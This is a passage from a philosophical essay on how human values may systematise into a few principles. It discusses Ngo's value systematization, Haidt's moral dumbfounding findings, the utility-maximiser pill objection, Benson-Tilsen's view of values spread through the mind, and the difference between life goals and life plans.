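If she does, her values will look much more like axioms and theorems. She may once have valued honesty for its own sake, but now she values it only when it reduces suffering, and will lie when lying reduces suffering more. But she held most of the theorems before the axiom, and chose the axiom because it fitted them. Arithmetic developed in the same order, since people used it for thousands of years before anyone wrote down axioms for it. So a mind that starts out as the coherentist picture describes could reorganise itself around axioms.

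Ngo admits that the idea is very speculative, and he also describes the reverse process. Someone who at first wants friends may end up caring mainly about a few particular friends, and someone who wants a successful career may come to care about one ambition. He adds that people have little urge to systematise outside morality; hardly anyone looks for a principle behind their taste in food, for example.

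Even in morality the urge may depend on upbringing. A comment under Ngo's essay cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people stories about offensive acts that harmed nobody, such as a man having sex with a dead chicken before eating it. Of the twelve groups Haidt studied, only the University of Pennsylvania students had a majority (73%) who tolerated this, usually because it hurt no one. When he asked working-class adults a few blocks away why it was wrong, many were baffled that anyone needed a reason. The students seem to have reduced more of their morality to a single principle. That could be a habit people learn at university rather than a view anyone would reach by thinking for long enough.

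### Why would anyone give up the old values?

Another commenter under *Value systematization* asks why a person who values three things for their own sake would ever replace them with a fourth. Even if the fourth summed up the other three, the person would still care about them. They might use the summary as a shortcut, but would check it against the originals from time to time. The commenter thinks the replacement happens because people forget to check. For example, a man who likes Alice and Bob finds it easier to think about "people" when he votes or gives to charity, and after enough years he cares about people in general.

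Ngo replies that the old values were often too unclear to keep. Someone may believe that it is right to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, wrong to push a man into its path to save the five, and irrelevant whether one acts with a lever or with one's hands. Each belief seems right on its own, but together they don't tell her what to do in a new case. A broader principle would, though she would have to give up at least one of the beliefs. She therefore has a good reason to change her values, but not necessarily to simplify them. She could instead decide hard cases one at a time and add an exception for each, as chess players do when they learn where the rules for beginners fail. This would make her values both clearer and more complicated.

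Critics of the idea that intelligent minds tend towards a single fixed goal ask whether you would take a pill that turned you into an expected utility maximiser. One critic emphatically would not, because he thinks his values depend on context and that a single fixed utility function would destroy most of them. For example, a man may want to win at chess against his brother but want to lose to his small daughter.

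The strength of the objection depends on what the pill does. Beating one's brother and losing to one's daughter are different outcomes, so a single utility function can favour both. A pill that made the man consistent would have to invent exact trade-offs where he has none, but this would add more to his preferences than it took away. He has a much better reason to refuse a pill that left him with one simple goal. So the objection is strong against the claim that people would choose to have only a few terminal values, but weaker against the claim that they would choose to be consistent.

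People might still arrive at a simple goal that they would have refused at the start. Someone who moves from caring about friends to caring about neighbours, then citizens, then everyone alive, may approve of each step when they take it. The critic who refused the pill said he would take other pills to weaken particular desires that interfered with what he valued more. Another person replied that a long series of such changes might lead towards a single goal. That is possible, but a person who removes one troublesome desire can still have many others.

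### Values spread through the mind

Reflection may also reach only part of a value. In *Ah Motiva 2*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues that a human value consists of many elements throughout the mind, rather than a single item such as a concept or plan. Someone who values a friend notices her in the street sooner than he would notice an acquaintance, and he misses her when he uses skills he usually exercises with her. If the two drift apart, any of these habits can revive the friendship. If he lost them all, along with everything he knew about her, he might still feel a moment's warmth on seeing her, but it would probably fade.

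According to Benson-Tilsen, even a liking for blueberries depends on more than a stored number. To like blueberries, a person has to know what they are, and people learn this partly by seeing and handling them. So the parts of the brain that recognise blueberries and guide the hand towards them have adapted to the liking.

Benson-Tilsen makes the claim only about human values as they are now, and he allows exceptions. Someone who values parliamentary government wants a certain procedure to settle public questions, including questions nobody has thought of yet. This value can govern many decisions without consisting of habits spread throughout the person's mind. He compares it to a table, which touches everything that rests on it but remains a separate object.

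The friendship example supports the coherentist picture well in one respect, since the habits sustain one another and none of them is the foundation. But the example is about what a value consists of, and a value made of many parts could still be terminal. The man may want his friend's company for its own sake, and may have taken up tennis only to see her. The example does show why an argument could change a person's principles without changing much of their behaviour. A man who concludes that strangers matter as much as his friends has changed a principle he can state in a sentence, but he will still notice his friends first, remember their birthdays and worry when they are ill. Some of Ngo's critics suspect that many self-described utilitarians are like this, with a principle they can state and other motives that conflict with it or are suppressed.

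### Organising a life around one goal

In one account of personal goals, an objective counts as a "life goal" only if a person wants it for its own sake, tries not to lose interest in it, cares about it in every part of life, and looks for more effective ways to achieve it. People without a life goal have only life plans, which they pursue within limits and usually to satisfy needs such as status or company.

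A doctor who works hard to save her patients may have a life plan rather than a life goal. If saving lives were her life goal, she would also ask whether she could save more by changing speciality, moving abroad or giving away part of her salary. Suppose she learned that a dull job in public health would save ten times as many people. The life goal would give her a strong reason to leave the hospital, because her work there was a means to that goal. With only a life plan, she could accept the figures and stay, because she also wants to treat patients, enjoy her colleagues' respect and use her skills.

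The axioms-and-consequences model fits the first doctor quite well, because many of her wants depend on one objective and change when her beliefs about how to achieve it change. It fits the second doctor much less well, though both may be equally kind and thoughtful. A life goal also need not be a quantity to maximise. Someone who aims to be a good parent may judge each day's conduct against an ideal, without adding up results over a lifetime.

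Even the first doctor's goal differs from an axiom in how she came to have it. On the same account, people choose a life goal much as they choose a career or a weekend's activity. Someone deciding whether to go skiing imagines a weekend of skiing and a weekend at home, and keeps redescribing them until one feels right. If skiing comes to feel right, staying home changes from "warm and cosy" to "lazy and boring", and the cold becomes a chance to toughen up. Simon's students similarly changed their ratings as they chose between jobs. A person who considers devoting their life to others may likewise come to see the sacrifices as meaningful, or decide against it and come to value their freedom more.

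A goal such as "do good impartially" also leaves much open. Two people who adopt it can disagree about whether to give others what they want or what would make them happy, and about whether it is good to create more happy people. Each will have to specify the goal, as Richardson's theory suggests, and may rely on other values to do so. Some people aim to do whatever they would endorse after long reflection, but two people who reflect in the same way may still reach different answers if they start with different intuitions.

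This account rests on introspection and examples, and nobody has used it to measure how many people have life goals. On this account, people can also lose their life goals. A life goal depends on the same psychological needs as any other plan, and under enough strain even a devoted person may give it up. People who have given one up sometimes say their past self feels like someone else. Researchers could study this by following people who say they have one overriding aim and recording what they do when a better way to achieve it would mean giving up work they enjoy or people they like being around.
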